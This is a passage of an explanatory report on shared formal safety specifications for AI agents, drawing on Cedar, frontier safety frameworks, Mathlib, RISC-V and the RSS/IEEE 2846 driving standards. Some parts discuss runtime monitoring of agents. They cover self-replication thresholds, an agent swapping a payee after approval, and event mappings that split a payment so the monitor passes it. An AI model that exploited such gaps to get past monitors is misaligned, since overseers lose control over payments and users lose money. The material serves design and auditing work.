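Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, so with this policy alone, the agent could write only to the reports folder. A company can also write "forbid" policies, which override any permission.

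Cedar's developers wrote a formal specification of the language in Lean and proved properties of it, including that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. The proofs apply to the specification, but companies run a separate program written in Rust. The developers therefore run random tests on both the specification and the program and look for different answers. This can find errors in the program but cannot rule them out.

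The designers also kept Cedar simple enough for another program to translate policies exactly into logic. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, this lets a company check that a rewritten policy preserves existing permissions. Maintainers of a shared library would want the same check whenever they tidied up an entry.

CNCF accepted Cedar at its Sandbox level in October 2025. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* describes the foundation as a neutral home for early-stage projects. The move makes it easier for Amazon's competitors to help run Cedar, though it does not by itself mean that they do. Cedar has a public repository for proposals to change the language and another for software that connects it to AI agents.

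Companies that adopt Cedar share its language, its software and the proofs about it, but each writes its own policies. Developers could write a shared library's permission entries in Cedar, but Cedar does not supply them. Kumar and Jha say that Cedar policies do not naturally express rules about a model's behaviour, such as when it should refuse a request.

AWS has also released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about agents. A Dogwood policy can refer to an agent's past actions. The airline rule needs this because it requires a check for flown flights before any cancellation. Dogwood could be useful for a library, but it also adds to the number of policy languages, which Kumar and Jha had already complained about.

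AI companies have gone further in sharing the formats their software uses to communicate. Open Responses, a format for sending requests to language models, grew out of an OpenAI interface, and AWS reports that a growing number of model providers use it. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP, a protocol for connecting models to tools, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. These formats define how messages are structured but not what an agent may do. Still, if two agents record their tool calls in the same format, their developers will have less work on event mappings.

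### Safety documents in prose

People from competing companies have also written a template together for describing safety tests, the AI Safety Test Specification Schema. It was published by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Two Microsoft researchers led the work, with co-authors from Intel, Qualcomm, ByteDance, universities and smaller firms. The template has fields for the test's name and authors, the hazards and languages it covers, the people who labelled the data, and the procedure for running and scoring the test. MLCommons made it for version 0.5 of its safety benchmark, which was a proof of concept.

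A completed template documents a test, but despite the schema's name, it is not a formal specification, because no program could use it to decide whether a system behaves acceptably. Two testers might follow the same description and still disagree about whether a particular reply is offensive. People from rival companies did agree to include places in the template for known limitations and a revision history, both of which a library entry would need.

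The companies' safety frameworks have far more ambitious content but no common text. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by August of that year, and finds eight themes in all three, including threat models, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. The overlap is real, but it weakens when one reads the thresholds. For help with biological weapons, the thresholds at which a model would count as dangerous were roughly as follows:

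- Google DeepMind: the model significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, compared with other means.
- OpenAI, for its "high" level: the model gives meaningfully better help that lets anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat, or it enables an expert to develop a new kind.
- Anthropic: access to the model substantially increases the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks.

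Suppose a model helps biology students a little but is useless to everyone else. OpenAI would have to decide whether the help is meaningful, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether it is significant. Anthropic would have to estimate how likely anyone is to misuse the model. The three companies could run identical tests and reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake.

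One threshold was nearly machine-checkable. Anthropic treated a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks as an early sign that a model could replicate itself without human help. A program can calculate that rate if someone has defined success on each task. Google DeepMind described nearly the same danger, a model that acquires resources and uses them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, but gave no number. The companies would first have to agree on the tasks before the two descriptions could become one formal entry. All three companies have revised their frameworks since 2024, each by its own process.

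The companies' behaviour guidelines have the same limitation. OpenAI maintains its Model Spec and Anthropic maintains its constitution, and each can change its own document without the other's consent. Kumar and Jha note that a developer cannot combine a constitution with Cedar policies even when both express the same constraint.

### A public attempt to build the tools

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, set out to pay for tools that would let people write formal specifications together. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) presents the plan. Dalrymple directs the programme and was also the first author of the "guaranteed safe AI" proposal, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier.

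The programme has three parts. The first is a common language and platform in which people maintain mathematical models of the world, write safety specifications and check proofs. The second uses advanced AI to help experts build the models and to train systems that a verifier can check against those models. The third applies such a system to a real problem, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or running clinical trials.

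Dalrymple wants experts who are not mathematicians to be able to use the platform. He also wants models from different fields to fit together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model changes electricity demand in a grid model. AI assistants would help write the models, and teams of people would audit them. An AI system could then submit a proof that its actions keep the probability of a defined harm below some limit. If the checker rejected the proof, the system would revise its work and try again.

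VNN-LIB and Cedar leave users to model almost all effects on the world themselves, so this part of the plan would fill a gap. The proposed applications are also sensible, because engineers already have decent models of electricity grids and supply chains. It would still be difficult to model how people respond to persuasion or how a new disease would spread.

It also does not commit AI developers to using the results. Most of the intended users of the first part are experts in fields such as energy and public health. The second part would happen inside a single UK organisation, which would not publish much of its research by default, although ARIA would encourage it to share information needed for compatibility and joint safety. The plan dates from 2024 and shows what a public funder was willing to attempt, rather than existing practice.

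The table compares the examples on the four features that a shared safety library would need to combine.

| Example | Shared by rivals | Formal | About safety | Jointly maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB and the VNN-COMP specifications | Yes, by teams that build verifiers | Yes, though ONNX has no formal semantics | Partly: robustness, aircraft and control tasks | Yes, mainly by university researchers |
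| Cedar | The language is open to all; companies write their own policies | Yes | Permissions only | CNCF hosts it, at an early stage |
| Open Responses, MCP and A2A | Yes, including AI companies | Machine-readable formats only | No | The Agentic AI Foundation hosts them |
| MLCommons schema | Yes, people from several companies wrote it | No | Yes, it documents safety tests | Written jointly for the version 0.5 benchmark |
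| Safety frameworks and behaviour guidelines | Similar topics, separate texts | No | Yes | No, each company maintains its own |
| ARIA's platform (2024 plan) | Intended for many fields | Planned | Planned, including effects on the world | Planned |

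## What have shared formal specifications achieved in other fields?

AI developers have no shared safety library to learn from, but people in other fields have tried to share formal specifications, with mixed results. Mathematicians maintain a library of nearly two million lines. Competing chip makers accept one formal description of what their processors do. Companies that build self-driving cars set out to write a common mathematical model of safe driving, but settled for a list of assumptions that such a model should take into account. The steering committee of a young computer science library is mostly people from Amazon and Google DeepMind, which is the closest rival AI developers have come to running a formal library together.

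### Mathlib, a library for mathematics

Mathlib is a collection of definitions, theorems and proofs for Lean, the proof checker in which Cedar's developers wrote their specification. It began in 2017, when developers split much of Lean's core library off into a separate project, led at first by Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl of Carnegie Mellon University. According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), it had 140,000 lines, 73 contributors and 11 maintainers two years later. By 2025 it had 1.9 million lines and about 30 maintainers, as Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) report in *Growing Mathlib*. The number of lines per maintainer therefore grew from about 13,000 to over 60,000, though this comparison is rough because the 2019 count left out blank lines and comments.

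Mathematicians use the library for current research. They have used it to check a recent breakthrough by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao, and Kevin Buzzard is using it to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It also has some industrial use. SampCert, a verified framework for differential privacy (a way of publishing statistics without exposing individuals), builds on it.

Every change to Mathlib needs a review. Lean has already checked the proofs by then, so reviewers mainly judge whether a definition is general enough, is in the right place, and will be usable by other people. Anyone may comment, a group of experienced reviewers can recommend accepting a change, and a maintainer makes the final decision. In the year before the 2025 report, about one in three accepted changes had a reviewer's recommendation first. Dozens of small programs called linters handle routine work, such as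 checking layout or warning about outdated commands.

Even so, about 1,500 proposed changes were open in 2025, and the number was rising. Many contributors are volunteers, and most maintainers also have teaching, supervision or administrative duties. Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis (2020) noted in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* that experts maintain most large libraries of this kind and spend significant time doing so. If a safety library attracted similar interest, a shortage of reviewers would probably limit it well before a shortage of entries did.

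The reviewers would also have a harder job. A bad definition in Mathlib tends to show up when somebody tries to prove a familiar theorem about it and fails. A bad definition in a safety library may simply let every system pass. One of Lean's own conventions shows how easily this happens. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose somebody writes the spending limit as

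always (budget − payments today ≥ 0)

and uses natural numbers for both amounts. An agent with a budget of 3 that spends 5 satisfies the formula, and so does every other agent. Mathlib's developers have a prototype linter that warns about this kind of subtraction. It would be worth copying, but somebody had to know about the trap before they could write the linter.

Mathlib's definitions change constantly, and a change can break work that depends on them. So when contributors rename a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months and gives a warning that points to the new one. This handles renaming, the most common problem, but it wouldn't be enough if a definition's meaning changed. If version 2 of the folder rule counted deletion as a write, an unchanged agent that conformed to version 1 might violate version 2, so its developer would have to check it again.

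Changing the underlying language takes much more work. Lean 4 was incompatible with Lean 3, so the community moved the whole library across from 2021 to 2023. An automatic translator did part of the work, but people still spent ten months on a coordinated port of about a million lines. They left more than 5,000 notes in the text marking places where a faithful translation had not been possible, and about 1,500 remained in 2025.

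Mathlib has not become the common library for all of formal mathematics. The proof checker Isabelle has an archive of 4.8 million lines, which also covers a lot of computer science, and Mizar has a library of 3.7 million lines. A proof in one system does not automatically carry over to another. Mathlib is shared by people who had already chosen Lean, and a safety library would also have to choose a language or find a way to support several.

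### CSLib, the same idea for computer science

Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) want *CSLib* to do for computer science what Mathlib has done for mathematics. Their practical motive is that verifying software takes a lot of work. seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel (the central program that controls a computer), required more than 20 person-years of proof effort and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof. Developers could verify software with less effort if they could assemble it from parts already proved correct.

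The project has two halves. The first is a collection of formal definitions and proofs about algorithms, models of computation and logics for writing specifications, including temporal logic. Barrett and colleagues say that no unified collection of such logics exists yet. With one, a safety library written in Lean could take its "always" operator from CSLib instead of defining its own. The second half is an intermediate language called Boole. The plan is to translate programs from languages such as Rust and C++ into Boole, then prove in Lean that they meet their specifications.

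One of the paper's examples is merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order. The specification requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification. The example also states that sorting n items takes at most n × ⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so the limit for 8 items is 24. The count comes from markers that the programmer places in the code by hand, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could misplace one. The proof would still be valid, but the count would be wrong. An AI developer would face the same risk with an event mapping that left out some of an agent's writes.

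CSLib's organisation is more relevant here than its mathematics. A steering committee raises money and sets the direction, while a lead maintainer, two technical leads and two area maintainers look after the code. Five of the six founding committee members work at Amazon or Google DeepMind, and some of them also work at a university or at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. The two companies compete in AI, but their employees can evidently agree on what a formal library should contain. People review every contribution, partly because formalisations written by AI may contain errors.

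This is encouraging, but the material is easy to share. Neither company loses anything if the other has a correct definition of sorting, and both could use the library to train AI systems that write proofs. Nothing in the library restricts how either company's models behave. The project is also very new. When the white paper came out, the library contained a few models of computation, a logic and some elementary sorting and searching algorithms. The plan is to cover much of an undergraduate course by the end of 2026 and to have helped verify at least one sizeable real system by the end of 2027. It is too early to know whether the companies will stay involved when maintaining the library becomes tedious.

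### One description for rival chips

An instruction set is the list of basic operations that a processor can perform, with the exact effect of each. For example, on RISC-V, an open instruction set, dividing by zero returns a number whose binary digits are all 1, and the program continues. On Intel's processors, it raises an error. If one RISC-V chip returned 0 instead, programs that worked on other RISC-V chips could go wrong on it, and its buyers would complain.

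That gives chip makers a strong reason to agree. They sell different products, but they all want existing software to run on them, and they can still compete on speed, power consumption and price. It also matters who controls the instruction set. As *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (2021) explains, a nonprofit foundation controls RISC-V and does not limit who may build processors for it. Previously, researchers who wanted to verify software tended to invent a new instruction set for each project, because the existing ones were extremely complex, lacked an open specification or were protected by patents.

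RISC-V's official formal model is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. RISC-V came out of the University of California, Berkeley, and researchers at SRI International and the University of Cambridge did most of the early work on the Sail model, so no chip maker supplied the first draft. RISC-V International now maintains the model, and *SafeJIT* (2026) describes it as the "golden reference" for the instruction set. The same project also uses a Sail model of Intel's instruction set, which other people wrote independently, using Intel's manual and the behaviour of real chips. If that model disagrees with an Intel chip, the model needs correcting, whereas a RISC-V designer whose chip disagrees with the official model would normally have to look for a fault in the chip.

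Sail can turn one processor description into an emulator, which is a program that imitates the processor, and into definitions for different proof checkers (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, 2025). A chip designer can run a test program on both the emulator and the chip and compare the results. Researchers have also used the RISC-V model to build tools for verifying machine code.

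Agreement on what the instructions mean has not produced one form of the specification that suits everyone. *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* found the version that Sail generated for the proof checker Coq too long-winded to use, so it gave its own description and postponed the proof that this matched the official one. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) also defines the instructions directly in Coq, now renamed Rocq. The processor project found that Sail's standard tools did not connect to the model checkers that hardware engineers use. Someone has to show that each extra version matches the official one, which brings back some of the work that a shared model should remove.

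The model also describes the results of instructions but not how long they take, so a chip can follow it exactly and still leak a password through tiny timing differences. In this respect, RISC-V is a better precedent for compatibility than for safety.

### A formula for a safe distance

The driving example is closer to AI safety, because the specification was meant to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. It started at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argued that test driving could not establish the safety of self-driving cars, because a developer would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show a rate of one fatality per billion hours, and start again after any change to the planning software.

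They proposed a set of mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules formalise the legal duty to take reasonable care, beginning with "do not hit someone from behind". Suppose a rear car follows a front car. The front car may brake suddenly, and the rear car needs a moment to respond, during which it might even be speeding up. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

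or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car will then brake by at least b_r, and the front car will brake by at most b_f, which the formula takes to be larger than b_r.

For example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 65.4 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

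A developer with more confidence in its brakes might set b_r to 6 m/s². The rear car then needs only 21² / 12 = 36.75 metres to stop after the response time, and the safe gap falls to 22.0 metres. Other choices give other answers:

| Rear car brakes by at least | Front car brakes by at most | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
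| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 27.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit (stops instantly) | 65.4 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always follows the rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rule requires the rear car to respond within ρ and then brake by at least b_r until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is the same for every row of the table, so two developers can accept the formula and the proof and still disagree about whether 22 metres is safe.

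Mobileye's researchers saw this difficulty. A high b_f makes the assumption more reliable but forces cars to leave very large gaps, and with no limit they would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary. They therefore argued that regulators should set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) likewise says that the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". That description is fair, but it means that the proof does not cover the contested part of the safety judgement.

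*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which reports on a project to validate RSS externally, points out that a car needs accurate measurements as well as the right equations. Changes in the environment can also make a situation unsafe while every car is obeying the rules. For example, a gap that was long enough on dry road may be too short once both cars reach ice.

### From a model of safe driving to a list of assumptions

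In December 2019, Intel announced that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, had approved work on a new standard, IEEE 2846. The standard would contain a formal mathematical model of safe decision-making that engineers could verify, along with a test method and tools for assessing whether a vehicle conformed. Intel would offer RSS as the starting point, and Jack Weast of Intel would lead the group. IEEE expected to publish the standard within a year.

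The first meeting took place on Intel's campus in January 2020. IEEE's minutes (2020) record that Nvidia, Arm, Baidu, Qualcomm and several others committed to taking part, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was undecided. By June the group had revised its official project request, and a Waymo employee had become vice chair. IEEE's status report for March to June 2020 gives the project's title as "Assumptions for Models in Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior" and describes RSS as one of several existing models to survey, along with SFF and Rulebook.

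The companies may have found it easier to agree on what a model should consider than on which model to use. Waymo may also have joined because Mobileye's formula was no longer going to be the standard. The timing fits, but the report doesn't connect the two events.

IEEE published the standard in April 2022. For a set of common driving situations, it lists the properties of other road users for which a developer must assume some limit. IEEE's January 2022 overview, prepared shortly before final approval, shows seven of these situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a junction with a blocked view. When a car follows another vehicle, the required assumption is

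β(t) ≤ β_max

where β(t) is the braking of the vehicle ahead at time t. β_max corresponds to b_f in the RSS formula. The standard gives no number for it, and the other three parameters of the formula, ρ, a and b_r, concern the developer's own car, whose behaviour the standard does not prescribe. The 40-metre car and the 22-metre car differ only in b_r, so their developers could make exactly the same assumption about the vehicle ahead.

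The group did give developers common situations, names and symbols, and a checklist of properties that they must not overlook. It also defined "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". But the standard contains no pass or fail criteria for a situation and leaves out errors in perception and prediction. According to IEEE's page on the working group, the standard also doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system.

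Other people have had to find the numbers. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes them from almost three hours of drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was about 2 m/s². German rules allow developers to assume braking of up to 10 m/s². If the car ahead never brakes by more than 2 m/s² and the rear car keeps the values ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_r = 4 m/s², a gap of 1.5 metres is enough to avoid a collision at 50 km/h. (This figure comes from calculating the two cars' motion directly, because the RSS formula assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one.) Nobody should drive that close, but the standard gives no number that would rule it out. IEEE has since published separate guidance on choosing values.

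Two carefully designed cars can also be dangerous to each other if their developers use different numbers. Suppose one developer assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² and sets b_r to 6, so its car follows at 22 metres. The car in front, from another developer, can brake at 10 m/s². In an emergency stop from 20 m/s, the rear car may hit the front one at about 28 km/h, because it needed a gap of 27 metres. In *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that systems that are each safe alongside the same reference system may not be safe alongside one another. They note that IEEE 2846 has no procedure for assessing conformity and does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe together.

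The group has lasted, though its membership has changed. Weast had stepped down by June 2022, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair. IEEE's May 2026 status report lists eight voting companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Intel and Mobileye are not among them. The group has completed an amendment that adds more situations and types of road user. Rival companies have therefore maintained a safety standard for years, even after the company that proposed it gave up the chair, though the standard requires much less of them than the original plan did.

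### Which conditions hold for AI

The table compares the conditions behind the four cases.

| Precedent | Stable thing to describe? | Does compatibility reward adoption? | Who supplied the first draft? | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Yes, though Lean and the library's definitions change | Yes, for people who use Lean | Lean's developers and academic researchers | Shortage of reviewers; separate libraries for other proof checkers |
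| CSLib | Mostly: algorithms are stable, everyday programming languages less so | Probably, for people who use Lean | People from Amazon, Google DeepMind, universities and other organisations | Whether it can support the verification of large real systems |
| RISC-V model in Sail | Yes, an agreed instruction set | Strongly, because software must run on different chips | Academic and nonprofit researchers | Timing, and a form that suits every tool |
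| IEEE 2846 | Partly: the physics is stable, but reasonable behaviour varies | Weakly | Intel and Mobileye offered RSS, and the group chose a narrower standard | Numbers, the car's own behaviour, and pass or fail criteria |

Rules about an agent's actions on ordinary software meet the first condition fairly well. Computers have had files, permissions and network connections for decades, and the folder rule would have made sense long before LLMs. Agents' tools change quickly, but developers can handle much of that change in their event mappings. Rules about deception are in a worse position than the driving standard was, because AI developers don't yet have a formula for deception. Car makers already had a good formula for their standard and disagreed about the numbers to put into it.

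AI safety specifications mostly lack a reward for compatibility. A RISC-V chip that departs from the specification may fail to run its customers' software, whereas an agent that writes outside its assigned folders still works with all the same tools and may even finish more tasks. Driving has the same problem, because a car that follows at 22 metres can use the same roads as one that follows at 40. AI companies need compatible message formats such as MCP, which may be one reason they have made more progress on those than on safety rules. Customers or regulators could create a reward for following safety specifications by requiring conformance.

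There is less evidence on whether it matters who writes the first draft. Mobileye offered competitors a model it already used in its own test fleet, so they had reason to suspect that the details favoured Mobileye, whereas RISC-V's researchers had no chips of their own to protect. But one case of a standard being narrowed doesn't show that a company's draft can't succeed, and AWS has at least reduced the concern with Cedar by moving it to a neutral foundation. If an AI developer offered the first version of a safety library, it would probably help to hand over control early and expect rivals to remove much of it.

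The maintainers of such a library would also have to decide how to handle parameter values. The spending limit, for example, caps an agent's total daily payments at B. A developer that sets B at $100 and one that sets it at $1 million could both conform to the same entry. The maintainers could fix B, but an agent that buys office supplies and one that runs a payroll need very different limits. The maintainers could at least require developers to state the values they used whenever they claim conformance. For cars, publishing the values of all four parameters would let anyone calculate that one car keeps a gap of 40 metres at 72 km/h and another keeps 22.

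## How would two developers use the same specification?

Suppose a library exists and two developers of travel-booking agents adopt its entry on payments. The entry, adapted from an example in Kumar and Jha, allows a payment above $100 only if the user confirmed the same payee and amount within the previous 60 seconds. Developer A's agent makes one payment at a time, while Developer B's agent fills a basket and pays for everything in a single call.

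### From a clause to a formula

Kumar and Jha's version requires `user.confirm_within(60s)` before the agent commits a charge above the user's threshold. They offer the syntax only as an illustration, and it leaves two things open. The 60 seconds could be the time the user has to answer, in which case the agent might pay an hour after a prompt "yes". Or it could be the greatest age a confirmation may have when the money goes out. The clause also doesn't specify what the user is confirming. A formula has to settle both points:

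always, for every payee p and amount a: if pay(p, a) occurs and a > 100, then confirm(p, a) occurred at least once in the last 60 seconds

or, in symbols,

G ∀p ∀a ((pay(p, a) ∧ a > 100) → ◆[0,60] confirm(p, a))

G and the arrow mean the same as in the folder rule, ∀ means "for every", and ∧ means "and". The new operator is ◆, or "once", which refers to the past. ◆[0,60] confirm(p, a) is true if the user confirmed that payee and that amount within the last 60 seconds. Since p and a appear on both sides of the arrow, confirming $300 for one hotel does not cover $310 for the same hotel or $300 for another.

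Basic temporal logic can express the order of events but not the amount of time between them. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use an extension called metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits and statements about every payee or amount. One of their formulas, which has nearly the same structure as the payment rule, allows an agent to execute an action only if somebody requested it in the last 8 hours. They tested it on a short log they wrote themselves. An existing monitor, MonPoly, accepted the action 6 hours after the request and reported a violation at 40 hours.

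MonPoly works by searching for violations. For the payment rule, with ¬ for "not", it would search for

pay(p, a) ∧ a > 100 ∧ ¬◆[0,60] confirm(p, a)

On a short record from developer A, the monitor would decide as follows.

| Time | Event | Age of matching confirmation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | confirm(Hotel Aurora, 300) | | Nothing to decide |
| 10:00:40 | pay(Hotel Aurora, 300) | 40 seconds | Allowed |
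| 10:01:10 | pay(Hotel Aurora, 300) | 70 seconds | Blocked |

The formula refers only to the past, so the monitor can check each payment before releasing it, and it can discard a confirmation after 60 seconds. The formula has a flaw that doesn't show in this record, but both developers start with it unchanged.

### One formula, two event mappings

Neither agent produces events called pay or confirm, so each developer has to write an event mapping. A's mapping is short. A's payment tool logs a payee and an amount in cents, so the mapping divides the amount by 100 and turns each log line into one pay event. When the user taps "Approve", it produces a confirm event with the payee and amount shown on the screen.

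B has more to decide, because a basket can have several lines for the same payee. Suppose the basket holds three nights at Hotel Aurora, each on its own line at $100, and the user has confirmed nothing. If B turns every line into a pay event, the monitor receives pay(Hotel Aurora, 100) three times. None of these exceeds $100, so the monitor allows the basket, and $300 leaves the user's account without a confirmation. If B first adds up the lines for each payee, the same monitor, checking the same formula, receives pay(Hotel Aurora, 300) and blocks the basket.

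B can also get the confirmation wrong. Suppose the user approves $300 for Hotel Aurora, and the agent then swaps in Hotel Borealis at the same price. If B's mapping takes the payee from the submitted basket instead of the screen the user saw, it produces confirm(Hotel Borealis, 300) followed by pay(Hotel Borealis, 300). These events match, so the monitor does not detect that the user never approved the payment.

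European payment law has a similar rule. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, requires that the payer's approval code be specific to the amount and the payee, and that any change to either invalidate the code. For a batch of payments, however, the code is tied to the total amount and the list of payees. A user who approves a $500 basket for a hotel and an airline may therefore satisfy the regulation but not the shared formula, which requires the user to confirm $300 for one and $200 for the other. B could show the user each payee's amount, which is reasonable for two payees but less so for the large batches in a question to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, which might contain thousands. The library might need a separate entry for those.

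Confirmations in free text are even harder. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, a system that turns the messages in a conversation into the simple statements a temporal formula refers to. If B's users type "yes, book it" instead of tapping a button, B's mapping has to resolve what "it" refers to. The guarantee then depends on how often the mapping is correct, much as a rule against harmful replies depends on the accuracy of its classifier.

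Clock differences can also change the monitor's decision. If the clock on A's payment server is 15 seconds behind the user's phone, the server records the 10:01:10 payment as 10:00:55, and the monitor allows it.

Kekatos and colleagues have some evidence on how much the mapping matters. They checked recorded agent runs against five general rules, one of which requires approval before a financial action. Their mapping classified tool calls by keywords in the tools' names. At first it misclassified some read-only calls as approvals or payments, and a short keyword for "acknowledge" matched unrelated Slack tools. After they corrected these errors, the monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%, and false alarms on ordinary runs fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

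On a second collection of 483 recorded attacks, they ran four monitors on the same events, and all four flagged the same 347. When they tried four different mappings instead, the share of attacks flagged ranged from 61.7% to 73.1%. Keyword matching is crude, and developers who know their own tools should do better, but they would also have more reason to choose a mapping that produces few violations.

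The payment rule could not have been tested on those recordings, because the three attack collections in the study had no real timestamps and almost no explicit approvals. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, an approval number, and the state before and after the action. There is no separate field for an amount of money, so the payment rule would need at least one more. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which gives developers common names for the steps in an agent's logs, could save some of the mapping work. It is still marked as in development, though, and a common name for a tool call would not show whether three $100 log lines are one payment or three.

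### Checking a mapping from outside

An outside tester could find B's first mistake without reading any code. The library could publish test purchases and the events each should produce: one payment of exactly $100, one of $100.01, three $100 lines from the same seller, and a basket whose payee changes after approval. B would run them in a test environment, and the tester would see only the purchases and the resulting events. A mapping could still pass every test and be wrong about an unusual purchase, such as a refund combined with a new booking.

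An auditor could compare B's events with the records that other companies keep of real purchases. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, the user or the agent signs a "mandate" for each payment, and the company that processes the payment returns a signed receipt. The provider of the user's payment details can also hold copies. If a receipt shows $300 to Hotel Aurora and B's monitor received three payments of $100, B's mapping is wrong. These records are meant as evidence in disputes, and AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep them, so using them for audits would require additional agreements. AP2 also lets a user approve limits in advance and leave the agent to sign the final purchase. The shared rule would block such a purchase if it exceeded $100 and had no confirmation from the last 60 seconds.

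B may not want to show an auditor its customers' purchases either. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (2025) presents a protocol in which both sides know the specification, but the outside monitor learns only whether the system satisfies it. That suits a public library of specifications. In *Sharing The Secret*, Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026) speed up this kind of monitoring by dividing the work among several computers. To hide the number 300 from three computers, for example, B could pick 412 and 655 at random, make the third piece 233, and give each computer one piece. The three pieces add up to 1,300, whose last three digits are 300, but any two of them reveal nothing about the number. The computers can then calculate with their pieces without putting the number back together.

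Earlier methods often took tens of minutes to check even simple specifications. Karimi and colleagues report well under a second per step in most of their tests, which included access control and blood-sugar monitoring. They assume that every computer follows the protocol and that the computers do not all pool their pieces. An industry group, a regulator and an auditor could each run one of the computers. But the method checks only the events that B feeds into it. If B's mapping splits $300 into three payments of $100, the check will still show that B complied, so the test purchases or the receipts are still necessary.

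### When two specifications conflict

Suppose both developers also adopt an entry from a bank's fraud team. It requires a payment above $100 to wait at least five minutes after the user confirms it, so that the user has time to reconsider:

always, for every p and a: if pay(p, a) occurs and a > 100, then confirm(p, a) did not occur in the last 300 seconds

Kumar and Jha propose that overlapping specifications normally combine by conjunction, so the system must satisfy both. They also propose that a compiler, a program that turns written specifications into something a monitor can run, check for conflicts before anyone deploys them. An agent can satisfy both payment rules by never paying more than $100, so a compiler that checked only whether some record satisfies both would find no conflict. It should check whether any record that satisfies both contains a payment above $100.

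Let the payment happen at time t. The first rule requires a confirmation at some time s with t − 60 ≤ s ≤ t. The second rule forbids a confirmation at any s with t − 300 ≤ s ≤ t. The first interval lies inside the second, so no suitable s exists, and together the two rules ban all payments above $100. An SMT solver can work this out almost instantly. It is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or shows that there are none. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* uses such a solver on each tool call that an agent proposes. A library could run one earlier, when somebody submits the second entry. No program can decide for every formula of first-order logic whether it can be satisfied, so the library would have to restrict its language, as Cedar's designers did.

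Some conflicts arise only in certain circumstances. If a third entry requires the agent to pay hotel deposits by their deadline, the agent can follow both that entry and the 60-second rule as long as the user answers. If the user is asleep when a $200 deposit falls due, the agent has to break one of them. A solver can find this scenario, but people have to decide which rule takes priority. In Cedar, a prohibition always takes priority, which here would mean losing the booking. That seems right for payments, but it would be a poor default if the overdue action were an emergency alert.

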